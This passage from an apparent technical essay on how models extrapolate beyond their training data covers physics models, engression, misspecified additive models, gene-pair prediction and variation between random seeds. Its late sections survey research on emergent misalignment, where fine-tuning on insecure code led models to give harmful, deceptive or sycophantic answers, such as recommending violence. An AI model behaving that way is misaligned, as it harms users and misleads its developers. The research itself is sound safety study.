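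A charge of −1 is outside the range seen in training. Every particle in the external field circled the same way during training, and nothing in the data linked that direction to the charge. The models without the factored form mostly kept that direction on the ring, so they did worse than chance there. In the factored model, changing θ from 1 to −1 reverses the force, and the particles circle the other way.

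The same form worked for gravity in a simulated layer of shallow water. A factored model trained with gravity at 1.0 had about the same tiny error at 1.5 as at 1.0, while a model in which gravity entered through an unrestricted network had an error larger than the variance of the true motion. For charged particles on the ring, the model already had the right formula, so adding a second charge to the training data made no measurable difference at charges of 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

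The formula extends the model to new values of θ, but g and h remain ordinary learned functions of z, so new states can still cause errors. On the grid, particles with reversed charge gradually moved into states that the training data did not cover, and the error in their speed grew from 4.6% after 25 steps to 36% after 200.

The model also fails on parameters for which nobody has supplied a formula. For example, a particle's width affects the force through a bell curve instead of simply multiplying it. The table shows the error when a parameter like this is changed, as a multiple of the in-distribution (ID) error.

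| Changed parameter | Factored model's error |
|---|---|
| Particle width, on the ring | 111 times the ID error |
| Pressure exponent, in the fluid | about a billion times |
| Particle width, on the grid | 7 times |

The figure of a billion is less dramatic than it looks, because the fluid model's in-distribution error was almost zero. In absolute terms, its errors were 0.75 and 0.27 for the two new exponents, where 1 equals the variance of the true motion. Control models that received the missing physics did well in all three cases, so the systems were learnable. A designer who knew exactly how the width enters the bell curve could build in that formula instead of a multiplication.

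### Noise that reveals the function beyond the data

Often we know only that the output rises with the input. Then f₁(45) is at least f₁(38), but we have no upper limit for it. If we also know that the slope is at most L, the output at a distance δ beyond the data lies in an interval of length Lδ.

Random variation in the data can narrow this interval if it enters before the function is applied, as in DExtrI, the method for learning drug interactions from single-drug data. *Engression* studies this idea for a single variable, using the model Y = g(X + η), which adds the noise η to the input, instead of the usual Y = g(X) + η, which adds it to the output. The first model would suit an oven whose actual temperature varies around the setting X.

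To see how noise before the function helps, suppose the settings run from 5 to 10, the noise is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and g(u) = u². All the analyst knows about g and the noise is that g is rising and the median noise is zero.

1. The median response at each setting x is g(x), so the data give g between 5 and 10.
2. At setting 6, the 90th percentile of the response is 57.76. The median curve reaches this value at 7.6, so the 90th percentile of the noise must be 7.6 − 6 = 1.6.
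3. At setting 10, the 90th percentile of the response is 134.56. The noise there is again 1.6, so g(11.6) = 134.56.

Repeating this with other percentiles gives g for inputs up to 12, although no setting was above 10. If the noise were added after applying g instead, the responses at setting 10 would scatter around g(10) = 100 and contain no information about g(11.6).

*Engression* proves that the method recovers g up to the largest training input plus the largest noise value, if g is smooth, strictly monotone and nonlinear and the noise is symmetric. More noise therefore lets the method extrapolate further. With a slope limit of L and noise of at most η_max, the uncertainty about the median falls from Lδ to L(δ − η_max), or to zero if δ is smaller than η_max.

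Engression and DExtrI both fit the whole distribution of responses, using the same loss. Ordinary regression fits only the mean or one percentile, which discards the information in steps 2 and 3.

One test involved predicting the level of one air pollutant from another, with training data only from the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. The networks had three to nine layers, and each was trained from ten random starts. The predictions of networks trained with engression stayed close to the data for some distance beyond the training range and then drifted away moderately. Networks of the same design trained with squared loss fitted the training range about as well, but their predictions beyond it spread out widely, especially with more layers.

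If the noise comes after the function, engression is usually wrong outside the data, though perhaps not wildly. *Engression* analyses a quadratic function with training data at only two inputs. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the straight line through the two median responses. Noise before a curved function would spread the responses more where the curve is steeper, so if the spread is the same at both inputs, only a straight line fits.

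As with DExtrI, the data cannot confirm that the noise comes before the function, because noise that comes after the function and grows with the input can produce exactly the same data.

### Reporting an interval

If the assumptions do not determine a single value, we can report the range of values they allow. The slope limit K from earlier gives such a range, but only if we know K. Pfister and Bühlmann (2026), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the limits from the data instead, by assuming that the function's slope outside the support is never more extreme than its slope inside.

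Suppose that on dry days the chance of lightning is 6% at 38 degrees, the top of the training range, and that within this range each extra degree adds between 0 and 0.3 percentage points. For a 45-degree day, the bounds are

6 + 7·0 = 6% and 6 + 7·0.3 = 8.1%.

In general, the method can start from any point in the support, and it uses the starting points that give the tightest bounds. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that fits on the support and obeys the slope limits lies between these bounds, and that such functions can come arbitrarily close to either bound. If we need a single prediction, the midpoint, here 7.05%, has the smallest worst-case squared error.

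We can also limit the curvature instead of the slope. If the slope at 38 degrees is 0.3 and the second derivative in the training range lies between −0.01 and 0.02, Taylor's theorem gives

6 + 7·0.3 + (7²/2)·(−0.01) = 7.9% and 6 + 7·0.3 + (7²/2)·0.02 = 8.6%.

This interval is narrower, but most of it lies above the first one. Choosing which derivative to limit is therefore an assumption too.

The same method can produce prediction intervals, which should contain the actual outcome with a given probability. For a 90% interval, we take the lower bound on the 5th percentile and the upper bound on the 95th. Inside the support, the two bounds on each percentile coincide, so this is an ordinary prediction interval. Outside the support, the interval can widen. It contains the outcome at least 90% of the time if both percentile curves satisfy the derivative assumption. The analyst has to estimate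 the derivatives from noisy data, which is difficult with many variables.

Pfister and Bühlmann illustrate the benefit of their intervals with two simulated datasets, one from a straight line and one from a curve. Linear regression fitted both about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30, but it extrapolated well only for the straight line. Pfister and Bühlmann's intervals stayed narrow for the straight line and widened for the curve.

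The gap between the bounds, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, measures how much a prediction depends on extrapolation. Unlike distance from the training data, this score depends on which variables affect the output. For example, if the output never changes with wind speed in the training data, an extreme wind speed does not widen the gap.

On the sine data, the slope varies between −1 and 1, so the bounds at 3π are about −6.3 and 6.3. They contain the sine's value of 0 and exclude the Taylor polynomial's value of 796, but they are much too wide to be useful for a function that stays between −1 and 1. If the data came from the polynomial instead, the bounds would be almost the same, and the true value of 796 would be far outside them.

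## What happens when the assumed structure is wrong

Suppose that the true function of two variables, each coded 0 or 1, is

y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁·x₂,

and that the training data contain every combination except (1, 1). The three known outputs are 0, 1 and 1. An additive model fits them perfectly and predicts 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 for (1, 1), where the true value is 2 + c. The prediction is wrong by exactly c, and c can be any number.

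The additive class is misspecified here because it does not contain the true function. Nothing in the training data depends on c, so neither retraining nor more data of the same kind would reveal the problem. Unstructured models with different starting weights may at least disagree about (1, 1), but every additive model that fits the data predicts 2. Other wrong rules fail in the same way, as the factored physics model did when its formula multiplied by a particle's width but the true law was a bell curve.

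### How misspecification enters the bound

The restricted error ratio τ limits the test error directly only if the class contains the true function. Dong and Ma also prove a version without this assumption. For each function in the class, average its training error and its test error, and let ε be the lowest average. Then every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ (8τ + 4)·ε + 4τ·(training error).

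The proof compares the learned function f with f*, the function that achieves ε. Since f*'s two errors average ε, neither is more than 2ε. Steps 1 and 3 use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b².

1. The test error of f is at most twice the test error of f* plus twice the squared disagreement between f and f* on Q. The first part is at most 4ε.
2. Both functions are in the class, so their squared disagreement on Q is at most τ times their squared disagreement on P.
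3. Their squared disagreement on P is at most twice the training error of f plus twice the training error of f*. The second part is again at most 4ε.

Together, these give 4ε + 2τ·(2·training error + 4ε), which is the bound. ∎

The example shows why τ multiplies ε, even though τ only concerns disagreements within the class. Let the three known combinations be equally common in training and let (1, 1) be the only test input, so that τ = 9. The additive function f* misses each known output by 0.3c and the unseen one by 0.1c, which gives ε = (0.09c² + 0.01c²)/2 = 0.05c². Training does not include the fourth output, so it removes the three errors of 0.3c. This moves the prediction for (1, 1) by 0.9c in the wrong direction, and the error there grows from 0.1c to c. The squared disagreement between f and f* is 0.09c² on P and 0.81c² on Q, a ratio of 9, which equals τ. The bound allows a test error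 of 76 · 0.05c² = 3.8c², and the actual test error is c².

When τ is large, predictions outside the training data can be far off even if ε is small. For example, if (0, 0) makes up 1% of the training data and the other two combinations make up 49.5% each, τ is 104 and ε falls to about c²/210, but the prediction for (1, 1) is still wrong by c.

An analyst can't calculate ε without outputs from Q. A bad fit in training shows that ε is large, because ε is at least half the lowest training error in the class, but ε can also be large when the fit is good.

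### When the data can expose the mistake

If the data include all four combinations, an additive function must satisfy

y(0, 0) + y(1, 1) − y(0, 1) − y(1, 0) = 0.

In the example, the left-hand side is c. The same check works for any two values of each variable, as long as the data contain all four combinations.

In the graph that links values occurring together, the four corners form a cycle, a route that returns to its start without repeating a link. Longer cycles also let us test the assumed structure. In an earlier example, the path warm–dry–cold–damp–mild–wet gave a prediction for warm, wet days. If the data also include some warm, wet days, they link wet back to warm and complete a cycle, so we can compare the prediction with the measured rate.

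Without a cycle, an additive model can fit any outputs whatsoever, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the truth is additive. For two variables, the number of independent checks is

seen combinations − values + connected pieces of the graph.

With 20 temperature levels and 30 rainfall levels, 49 well-placed combinations determine all 600 predictions of an additive model but provide no check on whether the model is right. An analyst who collects only those 49 therefore cannot tell whether an additive model was the right choice. Each further combination provides one check, up to 551 if all 600 are measured.

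Noise limits what a check can detect. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the check's result has a standard error of 1 point, so an interaction of 1 point would be hard to distinguish from chance. A check also covers only the combinations in its cycle, so no check can detect an interaction confined to an unseen combination or to a seen one that lies on no cycle.

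Failing the check may only mean that the effects add up on a different scale. Lightning rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 15% fail it, but their logarithms pass, because 1 · 15 = 3 · 5. The three western cells fit both a sum and a product, so a fourth cell is needed to tell which is right.

### Sums against deep networks on pairs of genes

Experiments on pairs of genes provide many such rectangles. Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down and then measure the expression of other genes, which is how much RNA the cell makes from each. The four corners are untreated cells, cells with gene A changed, cells with gene B changed, and cells with both changed.

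Interactions between genes can be extreme. If two genes can each perform the other's function, losing either one may barely slow a cell's growth, while losing both kills it. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality. A model that adds the two single effects would predict a nearly healthy cell.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well adding single-gene effects predicts the effect of changing two genes together. The data came from leukaemia cells in which other researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained seven deep learning models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this for five random splits. Five of the models were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of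 cell data. The additive baseline used no pairs and just added the two measured single-gene effects. Because expression was on a logarithmic scale, this amounts to multiplying the two fold changes.

All seven models had larger errors than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also looked for interactions in 1,000 genes for each of the 124 pairs, and found 5,035 among the 124,000 values, or about 4%. The additive baseline misses all of these because it assumes there are no interactions, but none of the deep models found them better than a second baseline that always predicts the expression of untreated cells. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and were rarely correct when they did. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had changed.

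*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets and used four of the datasets for combinations of perturbations. It too found that fine-tuned foundation models underestimate reinforcing effects.

The main objection to the 2025 result is about how error was measured. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual metrics were at fault. Deep models do beat what they call uninformative baselines on metrics they consider better calibrated, including one that gives more weight to genes whose expression changes. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out every gene that should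 stay the same. For pairs, they consider the recall of truly non-additive genes a relevant measure, and the deep models had done badly on it.

*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, 2026) added a second dataset of gene pairs, Joung–Zhang. The table gives the mean absolute errors of five of the eight methods and how often each beat the additive baseline.

| Method | Leukaemia data: error | Beat additive | Joung–Zhang: error | Beat additive |
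|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.0142 | | 0.0190 | |
| Ridge regression | 0.0118 | 60 of 75 | 0.0187 | 18 of 44 |
| CPA (neural network) | 0.0175 | 11 of 75 | 0.0192 | 29 of 44 |
| Transformer | 0.0215 | 8 of 75 | 0.0201 | 20 of 44 |
| GEARS (graph network) | 0.0336 | 0 of 75 | 0.0512 | 0 of 44 |

Interactions on Joung–Zhang averaged 104% of the total effect. If this figure is the size of the interaction relative to that of the whole response, the additive model was on average no better than predicting no change. CPA beat the additive model on most pairs, but not on mean error. So the additive model can fail badly even when none of the flexible networks is a reliable replacement.

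For the leukaemia data, Gao's figure of 68% and the 4% that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found measure different things. The 4% counts only values with a statistically clear interaction. Gao's figure measures total size, so it probably also includes many small departures and a good deal of measurement noise.

### A newer model that beats the sum

Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, report a network that beats the sum on the leukaemia data, at least on two measures. They fitted it only to single-gene experiments and used 20 pairs to decide which version to keep. To predict a pair, the network predicts the cell's expression after the change in gene A, then uses that prediction as input and applies the change in gene B. It also does this in the opposite order and averages the two results.

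OCCAM is therefore also a structured model. Its components are single-gene effects, as in the additive baseline, but it applies them one after the other instead of adding them. Although no part of the model is specific to a pair of genes, an interaction can arise because the effect of the second gene depends on the state the first one produced.

On 111 test pairs, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.853, compared with 0.833 for the sum, and the mean absolute error was 16% lower. The gain in correlation was 0.026 on the 36 pairs that departed most from additivity for their effect size, and 0.013 on the 36 that departed least. One would expect this difference if the model captures some real interactions.

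Part of the improvement is probably just smoothing, however. The sum includes the noise in both measured effects, while a trained network averages over many experiments. On the most additive pairs, OCCAM's predictions were slightly closer to one half of the measured cells than the other half was (0.01079 against 0.01104). Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its estimates, also beat the plain sum on the leukaemia data in Gao's comparison. The sum was still better than OCCAM at telling the pairs apart.

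### Allowing some interactions

An analyst who expects a few interactions can add terms for selected pairs of variables. But an interaction can't be detected from the data if the relevant combination of values is missing, and testing can also select interactions that don't exist. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false interactions on average if the true function were additive. Every unnecessary term enlarges the class, which either raises τ or leaves it unchanged.

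Another option is to allow every interaction but penalise its size. In the weather table, this means fitting a + b·w + c·r + d·w·r and adding λ·d² to the loss. With only the western data, d = 0 fits perfectly and incurs no penalty, so the model predicts 7% for warm, wet days, as the additive model does. The prediction is the same whether we code cold and dry as 0 or as −1, whereas keeping all four coefficients small gave 0% under the second coding.

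The penalty also shrinks real interactions. Suppose the data include warm, wet days and show an interaction of 6 points. With the rest of the model fixed, minimising (d − 6)² + λ·d² gives d = 6/(1 + λ), which is 3 points when λ = 1. If the data include no warm, wet days, the penalty sets d to 0, which gives the additive prediction and its error of c.

Interactions for different pairs may resemble each other, in which case measured pairs could help predict unmeasured ones. Gao found some evidence of this in the leukaemia data, where four shared patterns accounted for half of the variance in the interactions. The networks in that study did not use these patterns reliably, but a penalty that favours shared patterns might make them do so.

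Extra measurements are the most direct remedy. If the graph is connected, measuring any unseen combination closes a cycle and tests additivity at that point. It also gives the analyst the true value there, so the best combinations to measure are those the model will be used on most often. There are usually too many to measure them all, since even a hundred genes form 4,950 pairs. A random sample of 50 pairs can still show how common interactions are. If more than 6% of the pairs had a clear interaction, the sample would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. But it would not show which of the remaining 4,900 pairs interact.

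Where further experiments are too expensive, the additive model can help flag a flexible model's predictions that may be wrong. Gao measures additive disagreement, the distance between each prediction and the sum of the single effects. For GEARS on the leukaemia data, discarding the 20% of predictions with the largest disagreement reduced the mean error by 19%. Ranking predictions by the size of the predicted change worked equally well at that cutoff, so additive disagreement may mostly pick out large predictions. It was also much less useful for errors on the 20 most affected genes. It cannot detect a missed interaction, because a model that predicts exactly the sum has zero disagreement, however large c is.

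### When a flexible model is the better choice

If the training data covers all the combinations well, there is little reason to restrict the model. An unstructured class contains the true function, so its ε is zero, and its τ is the largest ratio of test to training probability.

Suppose that 10% of training days are warm and wet, each of the other three kinds makes up 30%, and all four kinds are equally common in the test data. For the unstructured class, τ is only 25/10 = 2.5. Let c again be the size of the interaction. Even with unlimited data from this training distribution, the additive fit is off by c/2 on warm, wet days and by c/6 on the other three kinds, so its test error is c²/12.

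With n training days and noise of variance σ² in each day's output, the unstructured model, which estimates each cell separately, has a test error of about 5σ²/n, while the additive model's is about 3.3σ²/n + c²/12. The unstructured model is better once n exceeds 20σ²/c², which is 80 days if the interaction c is half as large as σ and 2,000 days if it is a tenth as large. At this n, the interaction equals the standard error of its estimate, so leaving out a real interaction improves the predictions when it is smaller than that standard error.

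With many variables, no ordinary dataset covers every combination, so a flexible model has to predict the missing ones from similar inputs. This can still be more accurate than using an additive model. In the gas turbine test of DExtrI, the additive network's error was about six times that of the unstructured network.

Bendidi and colleagues compared OCCAM with an additive rule under different training coverage, using changes to single genes in several human cell lines. Here the additive rule adds a gene's effect in other cell lines to the untreated cells of the new one. For 611 genes in a liver line, training included the same genes in other lines and other genes in the liver line. OCCAM's predicted changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, compared with 0.23 for the additive rule. Noise in the transferred effects may explain some of this gap, but a gene's effect probably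 also depends on cell type. In two cell lines that were absent from the predictor's training, the additive rule had the higher correlation, although OCCAM was still better at telling the genes apart.

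## How reliable trained neural networks are on unfamiliar inputs

If the training data do not determine a network's output for some input, retraining the network may change that output. Researchers can therefore partly measure how much the data leave undetermined by retraining with the same data, architecture and optimiser but a different random seed. The seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

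### Retraining the same network

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a separate collection of about 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, strongly corrupted ones, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

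| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on corrupted images, so testing on ordinary images would have been little help in choosing the best copy for corrupted ones. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed in accuracy.

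In the medical case, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of test images (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain the difference. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared the predicted risks with how often patients actually had the disease. The two copies gave nearly identical results on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the new camera, so a clinic using that camera would get different risk estimates depending on the starting weights.

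Even a model of exactly the right form can fit its training data equally well with different parameters that lead to different predictions. D'Amour and colleagues describe a standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 4.5% in the second. The pair that gradient descent finds depends on the initial value of D.

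Retrained language models can differ even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They then tested pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%; guessing would give 50%.

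The low-scoring copies seem to have learned the shortcut that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that use this shortcut and the copies that take account of grammar lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space. But the 100 copies behaved fairly consistently on most other kinds of altered sentence.

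In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained 100 copies of a convolutional network to predict how well versions of a small protein bind to an antibody. The training data contained versions with one or two mutations. The networks agreed closely for up to two mutations, then diverged further with each additional one, as the proteins became less like the training data. Some of their predictions became too extreme to be plausible.

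Fahlberg and colleagues also made and tested, in the laboratory, proteins that the models had designed. Few of the ten-mutation designs from individual convolutional networks bound more strongly than the natural protein. Nearly all of those from simpler models did, and designs based on the median prediction of all 100 networks did about as well. Taking the median had therefore removed much of the harm from random starting weights. But success fell sharply with more mutations, and five selected designs with 20 mutations all bound less strongly than the natural protein.

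Models usually predict the effects of combining familiar mutations better than they predict results outside the range of their training data. In *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, models trained on single mutations ranked the effects of several mutations together fairly well, with average correlations mostly above 0.75. Linear regression also did well, so the effects were probably close to additive. When models trained only on proteins that worked worse than the natural one had to rank those that worked better, the correlation was below 0.3 on most datasets.

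More recent measurements show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a pretrained speech recogniser to 460 hours of clean recordings six times, starting from the same weights but using a different random seed each time. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest error on Common Voice. Increasing the clean training data from 100 to 460 hours made the fairness results more dependent on the seed. Increasing it to 960 hours and adding more difficult recordings reduced this dependence but did not remove it.

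Part of the spread between copies can be noise, because a finite test set favours some copies by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. The larger model's figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so almost all of its variation was real. The spread between seeds in the speech result also seems to be real, since testing accents on nearly four times as many recordings left it almost unchanged.

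Real variation between seeds makes it harder to compare methods. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected reported standard deviations between seeds of 0.2 to 2.4 points in medical imaging. Suppose that two methods each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a single trained copy of one scores 1 point higher than a single trained copy of the other. Their formula gives a 24% chance that the lower-scoring method is better on average, even with an unlimited test set. More training runs can reduce this chance.

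### What broad training data change

A network trained on weather from the whole world would have plenty of warm, wet days in its training data. Much of the benefit of large pretrained models probably comes from similarly broad data. Inputs that would be unfamiliar to a model with narrow training data are familiar to them, or combine familiar parts.

Large models can also be quite stable from seed to seed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining runs of a language model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on benchmarks. But an average may hide larger differences on rarer inputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to each next word. Larger models slowly became more alike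 late in training, while smaller ones did not. Agreement was weakest on rare words, for which the models had the least data.

Some predictions that look like extrapolation are mixtures of functions from training. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained a Transformer to continue a function from example points in its input. Every training function was either a sine wave or a straight line. When they gave the model points from a gently sloping sine wave, it predicted a curve of that shape, although none of the training functions looked like that.

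The training distribution determines this prediction. Because the example points contain noise, any set of them could have come from either a sine wave or a straight line, even if one is very unlikely. The best possible prediction is therefore an average of the training functions, weighted by how well each one fits the points. An average of sine waves and lines can be a sloping sine wave.

Such mixtures can become less accurate as they receive more examples. Suppose a model was trained on only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time, and it now receives tosses of a fair coin. After one head and one tail, the weighted average gives a 46% chance of heads. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the 60% coin is about 790 times as likely as the other, so the prediction is almost exactly 60%, which is further from the true 50%.

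In a case of true extrapolation, Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks on only two inputs, 0 and 1, each with a different label. All the networks learned the two labels, but their predictions between 0 and 1 varied widely. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs put some data in the gap and made the networks much more alike.

The support is obvious in this toy example but much harder to define for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20, and even 100 trillion words of training text contain only about 10¹⁴ of them. If the support is the set of sequences that appear in the training data, nearly every new paragraph lies outside it. Expanding it to all sequences that a person could conceivably write leaves almost nothing outside, so neither definition helps us decide when to trust a model.

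Images raise the same problem. A little noise in every pixel puts all possible images inside the support, but most are so improbable that no training set would contain anything like them. Müller and colleagues observe that a trained network cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny one, and that its predictions get worse before the probability reaches zero. They add that the support depends on the network. If a network is designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, an object in a new position is not really a new input. For real networks, familiarity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which differences the network ignores.

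AI can still succeed on new problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem open since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was new, but each step follows known rules, so much of the work may have been combining familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

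A computer could check the result, which also matters. If only one attempt in a thousand at a proof succeeds, 5,000 independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time, and a program that reliably rejects the failed attempts can pick it out. A medical model that was right once in a thousand attempts would be useless, because no program can check a diagnosis this way.

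### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

The same freedom affects how a language model behaves towards its users, as well as how accurate its outputs are. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make money quickly. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

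In the notation of the earlier sections, let v be 0 for requests to write code and 1 for all other requests. The fine-tuning data contain only requests with v = 0. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before fits these data, and so does a model that is harmful in general. The data do not determine which of these models training produces.

Several results suggest that models behave systematically on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separate models trained on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on 168 prompts from outside these subjects. Such similar rates would be surprising if each model had settled on arbitrary behaviour.

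Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the fine-tuning data fell. They tried several ways of varying the learning rate during training, but none produced a model that fitted the data equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. They could also partly predict which questions would get harmful answers. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores.

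A possible reason is that harmfulness in general is easier to learn than harmfulness in one subject. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution to be more efficient and more stable. If this is the reason, emergent misalignment resembles the voter example, where training produced a function that was simple by the training process's measure of simplicity but was not the intended one.

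The effect also depends on the model, the random seed and the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, became clearly misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with only one. The misalignment appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because the loss can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered its task.

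*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found that the behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. It suggests that some reported results may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and evaluations.

Quirks of this kind are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers caused the effect, not the prompts or the fine-tuning itself. They also measured eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall rate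 of misalignment could differ greatly in which of these they showed. The study used only one random seed, so we cannot tell how much of this difference came from chance.

Together, the studies are better evidence of systematic generalisation than of arbitrary behaviour. Training on harmful answers shifts a model's behaviour in a fairly consistent direction, but how much it shifts depends on the model's size, the training time, surface features of the data and sometimes the random seed. The shift may still surprise the developer, because testing the code the model writes would not reveal a change in its answers to other questions.

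### Whether tests can assure safety

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely used, general AI systems. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers in different ways, so they may behave differently in new situations. They argue that developers need a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour.

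They add that even data that single out the intended behaviour may not be enough. Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, which weights each candidate solution by its fit and its simplicity. For n training examples, ignoring smaller terms, a solution with average loss ℓ and complexity λ has the score

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

and the solution with the lower score gets more weight. Suppose that a simple but unsafe solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one, and a complexity 50 lower. The unsafe solution has the lower score as long as 0.01·n is less than 50·log n, which holds up to about 54,500 examples. With more data, the intended solution wins. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so this shows only that such a preference is possible, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a small Transformer that went through similar stages.

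One reply is that trial and error has been enough so far. Developers have made language models into useful assistants without a theory of how they generalise, and could continue to find and fix problems as they arise. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss this reply and answer it with the history of steam engines. Trial and error was enough at first, but as engineers raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents showed that they needed a theory of heat.

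Testing cannot cover every possible input, but it can give statistical evidence about the inputs a system will receive. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from real use contain no serious failure, we can be 95% confident that the serious failure rate is below about 0.1%. That would be good enough for many products, but a system that holds a million conversations a day could still fail almost a thousand times a day. The estimate also stops applying once users start asking for different things. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are therefore right that testing gives too little assurance about rare and new situations, but their argument gives no reason to disregard tests in familiar ones. They also acknowledge that it does not show the theory they want is achievable.

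### What practice can do

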